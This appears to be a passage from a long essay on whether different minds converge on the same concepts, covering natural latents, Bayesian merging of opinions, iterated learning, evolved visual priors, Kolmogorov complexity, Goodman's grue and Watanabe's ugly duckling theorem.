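They assume that the two minds, Alice and Bob, divide what they observe into the same X₁ and X₂, assign the same probabilities to every combination of the two, and each have a latent variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

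The lottery tickets show why. If Alice's latent is the date of the draw, Bob's must contain the date too, or the two tickets would still be correlated given his latent. His might also include the first ticket's numbers, but Alice's latent could still be extracted from it. Now suppose Alice's latent is the date together with the first ticket's numbers. Bob could use the whole second ticket as his latent. This is an odd choice, but it mediates, and nobody could work out the first ticket's numbers from it. So Alice's latent is guaranteed to be extractable from Bob's only if she keeps just what she could learn from each ticket on its own.

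This is the strongest mathematical support for premise 3, because the natural latent depends only on the probabilities of the observables and not on how either mind works. But the assumptions remove most of the ways minds differ. If Bob can't read dates, he and Alice don't share the same observables. If he is clearing out a drawer and only wants to know whether the tickets have expired, he may not bother with a latent that explains everything the tickets have in common. His concept of an expired ticket is then a function of Alice's date, but not the other way round. Assuming equal probabilities also means that any difference in their priors no longer affects these predictions.

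Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity is the same in both and accounts for everything that connects them. A father's height and his son's are correlated, for example, but no informative quantity can be read accurately both from the father's height alone and from the son's alone. Different minds could then explain the correlation with latents that don't translate into each other. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents don't always exist and expect the interesting ones to be approximate.

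The forum version of *Natural Latents* mentions a further gap, which concerns a looser kind of natural latent whose value the observations needn't settle completely. The authors had believed they could prove that wherever an approximate latent of the looser kind exists, one of the stricter kind does too. They later found a fatal flaw in the proof, and the problem remains open.

Even when Bob's latent determines Alice's, translating his into hers may be impractical. The product of two large primes determines the primes, but factoring it may take longer than anyone can wait. Lang and his co-authors raised this problem with Wentworth's earlier results, which also measure information without considering how a mind encodes it. Wentworth agreed completely and said it had become his main concern. In a later review of *Natural Abstractions*, Vanessa Kosoy made the related point that a theory about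 what all minds learn needs to consider what they can learn from limited data and computation.

The theorem also doesn't show that a mind will use a natural latent when one exists. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect it. A system that predicts one thing from another through a narrow channel has an incentive to send the smallest sufficient summary. A system that has to keep working when some of its inputs fail has an incentive to track whatever it can recover from the remaining inputs. Both reasons are about selection pressures, which favour the complete natural latent only in systems whose tasks require all of it.

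### Sensors and goals

In a 2024 conversation, Soto asked Wentworth whether pressure would still be a useful abstraction for someone who cared only about the exact position of one particle. Wentworth said it would. The particle's later position is part of the gas's later state, and pressure, volume and temperature summarise almost everything about an earlier state that helps predict a later one. Someone who cared only about the tenth significant digit of the position couldn't use any earlier measurement to do better than guessing, and wouldn't need an abstraction.

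Soto was not satisfied, because knowing the pressure in a box doesn't help an observer who wants to find a particular particle. Wentworth replied that observers can't choose freely what to track. Their observations limit which states they can tell apart, and chaos prevents ordinary observations from predicting a particle's position much later. Observers can only choose to discard even more information.

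This reply works well against strange goals. If a creature's survival depended on the later position of one molecule, thinking couldn't improve its chances, so selection wouldn't favor any particular model. A goal can shape a mind only if the mind can do something about it, and such goals are likely to depend on quantities that survive noise. Harwood suggests that one might prove that an agent can't pursue a goal better than at random unless the goal can be stated in natural abstractions. His own pixel game shows that such a theorem couldn't cover every environment, because a player can get a perfect score on a board with essentially no natural latents.

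The reply is weaker against ordinary differences. Freedom to discard more is enough to produce very different models, since one creature may keep only a gas's temperature and another only its pressure. Soto summed up the exchange by saying that an observer's senses determine which distinctions it can track, so different senses, and possibly different goals, may lead to different summaries. Wentworth agreed, and so gave up the version of premise 3 in which the mind contributes nothing. The remaining disagreement was about how much it contributes.

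In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Harwood extends the objection. He argues that two systems will reach the same abstractions only if they have similar sensors, surroundings, constraints and goals. If two systems are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one, only the first will form a concept of blue. A tarantula has no concept of Bulgaria and wouldn't acquire one from lectures on Bulgarian history. With this many conditions, Harwood says, the hypothesis comes close to the trivial claim that systems converge if they are exactly the same. He offers to take any abstraction and describe a system that would lack it.

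He could probably do so every time, but this would refute only the claim that all possible systems converge. The more important question is how much one would have to change a system to make it lose an abstraction. Harwood reports a suggestion from Alex Altair, another researcher, that small changes in goals might produce only small changes in abstractions, so large changes in abstractions would require wildly different goals. Harwood found this promising but knew of no work on it. The frog with a one-bit percept is a counterexample, because a small change in how often it feeds or lays eggs can make a completely different percept best. With two bits, the balance between its tasks makes no difference. Altair's suggestion is therefore more plausible for minds with some capacity to spare.

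### The reply from general capability

Wentworth accepts only one of Harwood's four conditions, that the systems share an environment. He says a lack of convergence between systems with different goals and constraints is the sort of evidence that would refute his hypothesis. But he adds the condition that the systems' goals must reward general-purpose abilities and that the systems must actually acquire them. Such systems could use nearly all the natural abstractions in their environment, picking up new ones when needed, as people do with types of snow. Narrower systems would select similar abstractions if they had similar senses and goals.

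His example is infrared light. Human eyes can't see it, but in 1800 the astronomer William Herschel noticed that a thermometer warmed up when he placed it just beyond the red end of a spectrum. People have since built infrared cameras, and they also use ultraviolet light, microwaves and radio waves. The redundancy condition helps explain why this is possible. Information that is present in many places usually affects many kinds of things, so a creature that lacks one sense can often detect it through another. A commenter on Harwood's post made a similar point about people who are deaf and blind, some of whom learn to follow speech by feeling a speaker's face.

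In the conversation with Soto, Wentworth explained why pursuing goals might favour this kind of generality. He gave the analogy of a game whose winning conditions are revealed only near the end. Until then, a player does best by gathering resources, information and versatile tools that will be useful whatever the conditions are. The same idea underlies his gooder regulator theorem, in which a system has to store information before it receives the problem it must solve. Soto added that such agents would keep building instruments to track more of the world, so the peculiarities of their original senses would matter less and less. He thought it reasonable to expect their abstractions to end up similar, but he wanted quantitative arguments.

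Harwood's honeybee example shows what one has to concede to make the reply. Bees dance to tell one another where to find flowers. Humans can understand the dance, but only because some people cared enough to study it for years. Harwood argues that most people would not call this converging naturally. He seems right, because being able to learn an abstraction is different from having arrived at it. Humans had no concept of infrared light for almost their entire history, and mice still have none. If premise 3 depends on general capability, it covers scientists much better than it covers most products of natural selection.

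The claim that general systems can use nearly all natural abstractions is also circular if a general system is defined as one that can do so. One could avoid this by defining generality as success at a wide range of goals and then proving that such success requires natural abstractions. Lang and his co-authors noted in 2023 that nobody had proved such a theorem. The theorems about competent agents come closest, but they take the description of the world as given.

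Wentworth argues instead that doing without natural abstractions, for example by simulating every particle, may take exponentially more computation or data, while summaries that don't match the world lead to mistakes. This argument is convincing for an agent that has to predict many different things. A narrower agent has another option: a summary that takes little computation or data and is accurate about everything the agent needs. The man clearing out his drawer, for example, makes no mistakes by classifying lottery tickets as expired or not.

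### Mixtures of speed and temperature

Wentworth told Harwood that his hypothesis predicts that even less capable agents use discrete abstractions. If this is right, two people can't have intuitive concepts of snow that differ by an arbitrarily small amount, although one might distinguish more kinds of snow than the other. As evidence, Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing the word. This shows that a human child has few candidate meanings to choose from, but that could be because human brains are alike rather than because the world offers few candidates.

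The mathematics doesn't settle whether the environment alone decides which abstractions are good. Lang and his co-authors observed that Wentworth's definitions pick out all the redundant information in a system at once and don't divide it into separate abstractions. The same is true of natural latents, as the gear with rotational velocity ω and temperature T shows. Let X₁ and X₂ be two patches of the metal. Each patch reveals both quantities, and the pair (ω, T) accounts for everything the patches have in common, so the pair is a natural latent. The blend ω + T is redundant but doesn't mediate, because someone who knew only the blend couldn't tell whether the gear was fast and cool or slow and hot, so either patch would still help them predict the other. Rejecting the blend seems right. But ω alone fails for the same reason, since the patches also share a temperature, and the pair (ω + T,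 ω − T) passes because it carries the same information as (ω, T).

One could try to separate the gear's speed from its temperature by looking at other observables. The gear's teeth drive a second gear, and the motions of the two gears are connected through speed but hardly at all through temperature. Speed is then a natural latent for those motions. The gear also warms its casing, so temperature is a natural latent for the heat in the gear and the casing. On this view, ordinary concepts are discrete because the world contains separate kinds of connection.

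But blends can also have connections of their own. Suppose the gear's shaft turns in two greased bearings, and the grease breaks down faster at high speeds and high temperatures. The wear on each bearing then depends on the same blend of speed and temperature. If nothing else connects the wear on the two bearings, and one can estimate the blend from the wear on either, the blend is a natural latent between them. A mechanic who maintained them might well have a name for it. Another grease would give a different blend, and a workshop that used a thousand greases could have a thousand natural blends, which would start to look like a continuous range.

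Soares similarly guessed that if the definition is loose enough to include windows, there will be very many natural abstractions, and a mind's architecture, training and objectives will largely determine which ones it notices. The bearings example supports the first part of his guess. It also suggests that discreteness depends on how many different kinds of connection an environment has, so it may hold in some environments but not others.

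### Choosing the variables

All of these definitions begin by dividing the world into variables, and Lang and his co-authors show that the choice of variables can change the result. Suppose two particles are always close together, either both near +5 metres or both near −5 metres. If the variables are the two positions, they contain redundant information, because you can tell from either one which side both particles are on. But a physicist might describe the same particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them. Then only the centre of mass tells you the side, because the distance is small in both cases, so the two variables contain no redundant information.

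Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours some divisions over others. Because things interact locally, it makes sense to describe the world by small regions of space and time, but not to use variables that mix distant regions. An evolving creature won't usually sense such mixtures either. How one describes the inside of each region doesn't matter, because a new description contains the same information. One of the three critics was still sceptical, because describing many particles by their centre of mass seems reasonable even though it combines regions that may be far apart, and because a series of local changes can add up to a non-local one.

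Locality rules out most absurd ways of dividing the world, but real senses don't always follow it. An ear separates a sound into frequencies, and to measure a frequency it has to combine the air pressure at many successive moments. A microphone divides the same sound into the pressure at each moment. When it records a steady hum, successive stretches of the recording repeat the same pitch, so the pitch is redundant among the microphone's variables. Among the ear's variables, the pitch may appear only as activity at a single frequency. A test for redundancy would therefore find the pitch in the microphone's variables but could miss it in the ear's, even though both contain it.

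## Whether shared evidence overcomes different priors

Two learners that divide the world into the same variables and make the same observations may still draw different conclusions if their priors differ. In his 2021 post, McDougall made similar priors a condition of convergence. His example was quantum mechanics, for which people struggle to form good abstractions. For a long time, teachers explained it through wave-particle duality, which he thought was a messy combination of two models. Newton's physics seems far more intuitive because it describes the part of the world we experience.

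The objection from priors concerns learners who have the same data and still disagree, so the example doesn't quite fit it. People who have never dealt with electrons directly are short of data, and with enough experience they might find quantum mechanics natural without any change in their priors. Another participant in the discussion similarly suggested that minds get closer to the natural abstraction as they gain data, and often have to break their old abstractions on the way. If Wentworth is right that data should swamp the prior for an extremely wide range of priors, a mind's prior affects how long it takes to find good abstractions but not which ones it finds, and the objection doesn't defeat premise 3.

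### How many observations it takes

Bayes' rule shows how much data this requires. For two rival hypotheses A and B and some data D, the rule in odds form is

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D | A) / P(D | B)].

The new odds are the prior odds multiplied by a factor that measures how much better A predicted the data than B did. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the multiplication into addition, so we can count both the prior and the evidence in bits, where one bit of evidence doubles the odds.

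Suppose a coin lands heads 89 per cent of the time, but a learner is so sure it is fair that she gives odds of 2²⁰⁰ to 1, or 200 bits, against the true hypothesis. Each head provides 0.83 bits of evidence for the true hypothesis and each tail 2.18 bits against it, so a toss favours it by half a bit on average. She will consider the two hypotheses equally likely after about 400 tosses, give or take roughly 40 depending on chance. On average, another 20 tosses will bring the odds to about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the true hypothesis.

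The calculation supports Wentworth, because an animal makes far more than 400 observations in a day. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the prior odds, so a learner who started at 2⁴⁰⁰ to 1 against, instead of 2²⁰⁰ to 1, would have needed only twice as many tosses.

The number of observations depends much more on how far the two hypotheses' predictions differ. If the coin landed heads 51.9 per cent of the time, each toss would provide about a thousandth of a bit, and she would need about 200,000 tosses. If the hypotheses predict exactly the same data, the last factor in Bayes' rule is always 1 and the odds never change.

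Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, illustrate this with two languages whose only word is Quine's invented "gavagai". It means "rabbit" in one language and "rabbit or hare" in the other, and speakers make a mistake 5 per cent of the time. Suppose a child is initially 60 per cent confident that she is hearing the rabbit-only language. If she hears the word a thousand times in front of rabbits, her confidence stays the same, because both languages predict this equally well. But hearing it once in front of a hare lowers her confidence to 7 per cent. So the data overcome the prior only if the child encounters hares and notices them. Past observations likewise cannot distinguish green from Nelson Goodman's made-up colour "grue", which matches green in all of them.

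### Merging of opinions

The coin learner compares two hypotheses, but a real mind has to weigh a great many. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about two observers who see the same endless stream of data and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Let P and Q be the probabilities that the observers give to every possible course of events, and x₁…xₙ the observations so far. Their disagreement after n observations is

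dₙ = the largest value of |P(A | x₁…xₙ) − Q(A | x₁…xₙ)|,

where A can be any event in the whole future of the stream. The theorem has one condition, which mathematicians call absolute continuity: if P gives an event zero probability, Q must do so too. Then dₙ goes to zero in every case except some to which Q gives a total probability of zero. If the condition holds in both directions, both observers are sure that they will end up agreeing. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, express this condition as agreement about which events are possible.

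QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* proves the theorem by tracking the probability Q gave to the data so far, divided by the probability P gave it. The first observer, who believes P, expects this ratio to stay the same on average. Because the ratio also can't be negative, it must settle down. New data would keep moving it if the observers still disagreed substantially about the future, so their predictions must be close once it has settled. The condition is necessary because, without it, the ratio could grow for ever in a world where Q was correct.

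The lecture simulates a sceptic and an optimist watching a coin that lands heads 65 per cent of the time. The sceptic starts as though she had seen one head and eight tails, and the optimist as though he had seen eight heads and one tail. At first, dₙ is 0.99. After 600 tosses, they nearly agree about the next toss, with forecasts only about one percentage point apart, but dₙ is still 0.23 because it also covers much finer questions, such as whether the long-run share of heads will exceed 64 per cent. It falls roughly as 5.85/√n, so it would take about 340,000 tosses to reach 0.01.

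The condition is stricter than it sounds. Suppose one observer is certain that the coin lands heads exactly 60 per cent of the time and another is certain of 70 per cent. Both think any finite run of heads and tails could occur, so neither will ever see anything he considered impossible. But each gives zero probability to the other's long-run share, so dₙ stays at 1 for ever. As QuantEcon notes, the theorem doesn't cover the simulated coin, because both observers in that simulation gave zero probability to a share of exactly 65 per cent. A different theorem ensures that those two observers come to agree.

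### Agreement without shared concepts

Merging would satisfy one assumption of Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about translation, that the two minds give the same probabilities to everything they observe. But merging only makes their predictions agree, and two minds can make identical predictions for very different reasons.

Suppose a box flashes either red or green. Ann believes it contains a biased coin, and she has the sceptic's prior about how often the coin comes up red. Ben believes it contains an urn that starts with one red ball and eight green ones. He thinks the box draws a ball, flashes its colour, and puts it back with another ball of the same colour. For Ben, the probability that the first two flashes are both red is 1/9 × 2/10, or 1/45. Ann gets the same probability by averaging over all the possible biases, and the two also assign equal probabilities to every other sequence.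 So no number of flashes can show which of them is right, even though Ann thinks nothing inside the box ever changes and Ben thinks every flash affects the next.

Ann and Ben could still each roughly calculate the other's main quantity, because after thousands of flashes the proportion of red balls in Ben's urn will be very close to the bias of Ann's coin. The theory of natural latents leads us to expect this, since any large batch of flashes is enough to estimate the long-run share of red. But they can't translate each other's beliefs about cause and effect. If somebody forced the box to flash red, Ben would expect slightly more red in future, whereas Ann would learn nothing, because she would think the coin had been placed by hand.

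Agents that can interfere with the world have evidence that passive observers lack. This fits Richens and Everitt's theorem that agents must know the causes to cope well with interventions. With this evidence, agreeing on predictions comes closer to sharing concepts, but only for things that both agents can interfere with.

### Too little data and missing hypotheses

Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of a prior as the amount of evidence a learner would need before adopting a hypothesis. Suppose one learner starts 5 bits against a hypothesis and another starts 15 bits against it. Both make the same twenty observations, each worth half a bit in favour of the hypothesis, for a total of 10 bits. The first learner now gives odds of 32 to 1 in favour and the second 32 to 1 against, though both have reasoned correctly. In a stable world, they would eventually agree, but if an animal has to act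 after twenty observations, its choice still depends on its prior.

Other priors would withstand any amount of data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by a factor, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. A learner that considers only straight lines will fit a straight line to a curve however many points it sees. Wentworth's "extremely wide range" presumably leaves out such priors, but they are not unusual. A mind with limited memory must assign zero probability to most possible hypotheses. Such limits drive minds to abstract, but also make them likely to violate the condition of Blackwell and Dubins's theorem.

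People sometimes escape a prior of zero by inventing a new hypothesis. No physicist in 1800 gave any weight to quantum mechanics, because nobody had thought of it, and Bayes' rule doesn't describe how anyone came to think of it a century later. Experiments the old theories could not explain led physicists to look for something new. If a mind can respond to failure this way, its zero priors need not be permanent. But this ability seems to belong to the general systems Wentworth had in mind in his reply to Harwood, and mice presumably have much less of it.

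### Learning from other learners

People learn many of their concepts from one another, in which case the data depend on someone's prior. Griffiths and Kalish study a chain of learners who all have the same prior and use Bayes' rule. The first learner sees some data, adopts a hypothesis, and uses it to produce new data. The second sees only those new data and does the same, and so on.

In a chain of learners, the outcome depends on how each learner chooses a hypothesis. Suppose they sample, so a learner who is 70 per cent confident in a hypothesis has a 70 per cent chance of adopting it. Later in the chain, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis then approaches that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever the first learner saw. This happens because the prior affects the chain at every step, while the first learner's data affect it only once.

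This can happen quickly, as the two "gavagai" languages show. Suppose half of the animals are hares, and each child learns from a single occasion on which the previous speaker either said the word or didn't. The prior for the rabbit-only language is again 60 per cent. The probability that the fifth learner uses the rabbit-only language is then 60.4 per cent if the first speaker uses it, and 59.4 per cent if the first speaker uses the other language. More examples would slow the drift but not change where it ends, as long as a learner could still mistake one language for the other.

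If learners instead always choose the most probable hypothesis, the strength of their prior matters much less. In the same example, about 95 per cent of later learners speak the rabbit-only language, whether its prior probability is 51 or 94 per cent. A slight bias shared by all the learners can therefore produce a nearly universal language. The 95 per cent figure depends on how often speakers make mistakes and how much the languages overlap. Griffiths and Kalish found no equally simple general result for this case, but they expect such chains to favour hypotheses with high prior probability too.

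These results weaken the evidence for natural abstractions that comes from isolated societies having similar concepts. The world's structure might explain the similarity, but so might the prior that all humans share. A species with a different prior could live in the same environment and pass down different concepts for just as long.

However, the learners in these chains learn only from one another's words, while real children also see the rabbits. Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, point out that the proof assumes a language carries no expectations about which things exist or how common they are. They show that if this assumption is dropped and each learner sees a representative sample of the world, the chain ends up close to what learners would believe on average after seeing such a sample, so the result depends on both the prior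 and the world.

They tested this on people with 36 squares that differed in size and brightness. The first person in each chain learned a random word for each square, and every later person learned from the previous person's answers. In some chains, the sizes had a gap in the middle, so every square was clearly small or clearly large. In others, the gap was in brightness, and the rest had no gap. After 20 people, the languages mostly followed the gaps. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance, the languages from chains with a size gap scored 0.70 for agreement with a division by size and 0.08 for brightness. Those from chains with a brightness gap scored 0.07 for size and 0.70 for brightness. Without a gap, the languages scored close to zero on both.

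There were only two chains of each kind, so the evidence is preliminary. It suggests that the world can determine people's categories when it has obvious gaps, and that other factors determine them when it doesn't.

*Mechanisms of Cognitive Development* (Sloutsky, 2010) describes Nick Chater and Morten Christiansen's distinction between learning about the natural world and learning to coordinate with others. A child learning what a word means needs to guess what everyone else guessed, which is easier because they share her biases, but when she guesses whether ice will hold her weight, she has to be right about the ice. Shared priors help people agree about words whether or not the words match the world, and selection can favor people who agree.

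### Selection acts on priors too

Evolution can shape priors as it shapes eyes. If selection favours priors that match the environment, animals that evolved in the same environment will tend to start with similar ones. This reply to the objection doesn't depend on swamping. When data are scarce, a learner makes the fewest errors on average if its prior matches the actual frequencies, so an inherited prior can partly substitute for observations that the learner has no time to make.

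Human vision offers some of the best evidence that priors match the environment. Seriès and Seitz (2013), in *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)*, explain that people's judgements depend more on their priors when the visual evidence is less certain. Researchers can therefore work out what a person expects to see by comparing their judgements of clear and noisy patterns. Girshick, Landy and Simoncelli (2011), in *Cardinal rules*, studied how people judge the orientation of lines and found that noisy patterns looked closer to horizontal or vertical than they were.

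Girshick and colleagues recovered a prior for each observer. The priors varied somewhat, but all had peaks near horizontal and vertical, and they matched the distribution of edge orientations that the researchers measured in photographs. So when people can't see a line clearly, they seem to guess an orientation that is common in the world.

The match doesn't show whether people inherit the prior or learn it. According to *The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources*, horizontal and vertical edges are more common than oblique ones in both natural and human-made surroundings, so people would learn much the same prior in a forest as in a city. *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes* reports that these orientations already predominate in what infants see at three weeks old, so babies could start learning the prior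 early.

The same paper describes experiments on kittens that grew up seeing only horizontal or only vertical lines. The kittens behaved as though blind to the other orientation, and biases in their vision remained even after years of normal experience. This shows that early experience can set a prior. The lasting biases are also a problem for Wentworth's reply, since those years must have supplied far more than a few hundred relevant observations. Unlike an ideal Bayesian, which never stops updating, a brain may stop adjusting some of its circuits once it has matured, and then more data will not help.

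Some human priors are easier to change than others. In one experiment that Seriès and Seitz review, people tended to see ellipses as circles viewed at an angle, but this tendency weakened after they saw many irregular ellipses. However, people may apply a new expectation only in the setting where they learned it. Someone can learn that light comes from an unusual direction in one setting and still assume elsewhere that it comes from above.

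### When the ancestors lived elsewhere

If selection shapes priors, then many differences between minds come from differences between their ancestors' environments. This supports premise 3 but changes its meaning. The environment that determines which abstractions a mind uses must include where its ancestors lived, so even two animals in the same field may have different environments in this sense.

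How much this matters depends on what the ancestral environments had in common. Tree trunks and horizons exist in most places on land, and *Neural tuning instantiates prior expectations in the human visual system* reports that the visual neurons of several mammal species favour horizontal and vertical edges. Many species should share priors about such widespread features, but not about local ones such as the colour of ripe fruit. Artificial networks have no ancestors, and their priors come partly from their designers' choice of architecture. Wentworth suggested to McDougall that this could help explain why some image classifiers rely on texture where people rely on shape.

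Where ancestral environments differed, the outcome depends on whether the new environment supplies enough evidence in time. Suppose one rustle in ten came from a predator where a mainland bird's ancestors lived, but only one in 10,000 on the island where another bird's ancestors lived. Both birds now live in the same wood and hear a rustle that is 50 times more likely if a cat is there than if it isn't. Starting from their ancestors' frequencies, the mainland bird should be 85 per cent confident that there is a cat, and the island bird only 0.5 per cent. The island bird needs about 10 more bits of evidence to become equally confident. It might collect them in an afternoon if it could watch cats from a safe perch. On the ground, the first convincing evidence may be a fatal attack. Selection may then correct the prior over many generations, if enough island birds survive.

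## Whether simplicity means the same for every system

Birds with different ancestors may start with different priors, but all minds might still prefer simple hypotheses, since none can store very complicated ones. This shared preference would support premise 3 where the evidence fits several hypotheses equally well. But two systems that both choose the simplest abstraction that fits their evidence can choose different abstractions if they measure simplicity differently, and they can keep them for as long as both fit. The objection is therefore that the argument depends on which hypotheses humans find simple, although McDougall told Wentworth that his argument didn't seem to.

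A preference for simplicity is a kind of prior. Culbertson and Kirby (2016), in *Simplicity and Specificity in Language*, explain the connection through information theory. In an ideal code, a hypothesis h with prior probability P(h) has a description of −log₂P(h) bits, so a hypothesis with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10. The most probable hypothesis given some data D is then the one that minimises

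−log₂P(h) − log₂P(D | h),

which is the length of the hypothesis plus the length of the data when one uses the hypothesis to describe them.

But any prior can be converted into a code this way. Someone who suspects conspiracies everywhere has a code in which conspiracies have short descriptions. So a shared preference for simple hypotheses is no reason to expect minds to converge unless their codes are similar.

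### The length of the shortest program

Kolmogorov complexity looks like a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on anyone's mind. The complexity of a string of symbols x is the length of the shortest program that prints it:

K_U(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }.

Here U is a universal programming language, meaning one that can express any computation. U(p) is the output of program p, and |p| is the program's length in bits. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it.

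The definition mentions a particular language, but the invariance theorem limits how much the language matters. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin found it independently in the 1960s. For any two universal languages U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of LISP programs, which can all run in Python if one first adds a LISP interpreter written in Python. If the interpreter takes 5,000 bits, a string produced by a 700-bit LISP program has a Python program of at most 5,700 bits. The same interpreter works for every string, so the added length doesn't depend on the string. For a string whose shortest program is a billion bits long, 5,000 more bits hardly matter.

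The theorem fits well with Wentworth's claim that data swamp priors. If two learners each give a hypothesis a prior probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, with K measured in each learner's own language, their priors for it differ by a factor of at most about 2ᶜ. If c were 200 bits, this difference would match the prejudice that the coin learner overcame in about 400 tosses.

### Choosing among short descriptions

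The theorem constrains a mind much less if that mind never uses very long descriptions. Kolmogorov supposed that description lengths in reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, according to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008). If the constant is 300 bits, about 2 × 10⁹⁰ descriptions are shorter than that, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For any two hypotheses with descriptions this short, the theorem allows two languages to disagree about which is simpler.

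The constant can also be far larger than 300. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) points out that the constant has no upper limit, and that the theorem doesn't show how quickly different measures come to agree as strings get longer. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a universal machine designed to produce a string of zeros less often than any other string of the same length, so that a row of zeros counts as more complex than a jumbled string.

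Most people would call that machine unnatural, but it is hard to say why without assuming a standard of simplicity. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the choice of machine one of the unresolved problems in the field. It shows that choosing a machine amounts to choosing a way of encoding programs, and suggests that an encoding is easier to defend as intuitively natural than a machine is. This may help humans agree, but their intuitions about what is natural are part of what the argument from selection is supposed to explain.

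*In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2023) argues that the theorem has misled some psychologists, because it doesn't guarantee that the simpler of two things in one language will also be the simpler in another. A program that multiplies can be as short as one that adds if the language has both operations built in. If only addition is built in, the program that multiplies is longer, because it first has to define multiplication.

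Another of his examples shows how much this matters when data are scarce. An infant hears "thedogbitesthedog" without pauses and has to divide it into words. Suppose that each entry in its mental dictionary takes up one unit of memory, each letter in an entry takes another, and each use of an entry to describe what it heard takes one more. Storing the whole sentence as a single entry takes 1 + 17 + 1 = 19 units. Storing "thedog" and "bites" takes 2 + 11 + 3 = 16, so the infant that minimises memory will find these two words. (It won't separate "the" from "dog", which would take 19 units.)

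Now suppose that a different learner needs five units to open a new entry instead of one. Storing the whole sentence then takes 23 units and storing the two words takes 24, so this learner won't divide the sentence. If both learners next hear "thedogbites", they will agree, because the second learner now needs 26 units to describe both sentences with the two words, but 40 to store each sentence whole. The invariance theorem leads us to expect this sort of agreement when there is enough varied data. But a learner that has to act after one sentence will use whichever description is simplest for its own memory.

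### Grue

More data help us choose between hypotheses only if the hypotheses predict different data. Goodman designed the example of grue so that observations before a chosen date can't distinguish it from green. An object is grue if it is green and observed before 2100, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald that anyone has seen is both green and grue. But emeralds that miners first dig up in 2101 will be green if all emeralds are green, and blue if all emeralds are grue.

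To an English speaker, grue seems more complicated than green because its definition mentions a date. Goodman introduced a second colour, bleen, defined like grue but with blue and green swapped. Someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" would need the date to define green, as the colour of things that are grue if observed before 2100 and bleen otherwise. The two pairs of definitions are equally long, so each speaker finds the other's colours complicated.

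Suppose that mentioning the date takes 30 bits. Each speaker then gives odds of about a billion to one in favour of their own hypothesis, and no emerald found before 2100 can change these odds. Until then, the two speakers could disagree completely about the colour of later emeralds, but they would agree soon afterwards. If people misjudge an emerald's colour only once in a thousand times, each emerald found after 2100 provides about 10 bits of evidence, so three would bring the mistaken speaker to roughly even odds and a fourth would convince them.

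### The ugly duckling theorem

In 1969, Satosi Watanabe proved that we can't avoid this dependence on language by counting how many properties two things share and treating every property equally. His result, the ugly duckling theorem, implies that by this count a duckling resembles a swan exactly as much as two swans resemble each other.

Two swans (A and B) and a duckling (C) form 2³ = 8 classes if any collection of them, including the empty one, counts as a class.

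| Pair | Classes containing both | Classes containing neither |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | {A, B}, {A, B, C} | {C}, { } |
| A and C | {A, C}, {A, B, C} | {B}, { } |
| B and C | {B, C}, {A, B, C} | {A}, { } |

Three objects can be grouped into eight possible classes, and any two of the objects match on four of them. In general, n objects give 2ⁿ classes. Any two objects are both in a quarter of these classes and both outside another quarter, so they match on half.

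The swans become more alike only if some classes count for more than others. If the only classes that count are white birds and long-necked birds, A and B agree on both and C differs from them on both. If only the lake where a bird hatched counts, and A and C hatched on the same lake but B did not, A is more like the duckling than like the other swan. The psychologist Douglas Medin and his colleagues noted in 1993 that a zebra is more like a barber's pole than like a horse if stripes carry enough weight.

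A learner could favor classes with short definitions, which would rule out most arbitrary collections. But the length of a definition depends on which features already have names. The grue problem and the ugly duckling theorem both show that simplicity and similarity can guide a mind only after something has determined which features count.

### Quine's reply

Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, accepted this and argued that we are born with a standard of similarity. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Quine argued that without such an innate standard, no animal could acquire a habit, because all stimuli would be equally similar to one another.

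Quine then asked why this innate spacing fits the world well enough for our predictions to beat guessing. His answer was natural selection. Creatures that keep making wrong predictions tend to die before they reproduce, so the survivors inherit standards of similarity that fit the regularities around them. The blog *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reproduces one of his passages on this and says he is roughly right, but adds that we inherit dispositions to form such standards rather than the standards themselves.

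Some of the best evidence for Quine's view comes from experiments, reviewed by Endress, on how animals learn what causes sickness and pain. Animals readily associate a taste with later sickness, and a light or a sound with pain. They find it very hard or even impossible to associate a taste with pain or a light with sickness. Formally, all four associations are equally simple. But sickness usually comes from something the animal has eaten, while pain usually comes from something outside it, and there is evidence that animals don't have to learn this pattern. Selection seems to have made them favor, among equally simple hypotheses, the ones that are more often true.

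However, selection can only act on the results that using a category actually had. If two categories covered the same things everywhere our ancestors lived, using either would have led to the same successes and failures. All our ancestors lived before 2100, so selection can't have favoured green over grue for making better predictions.

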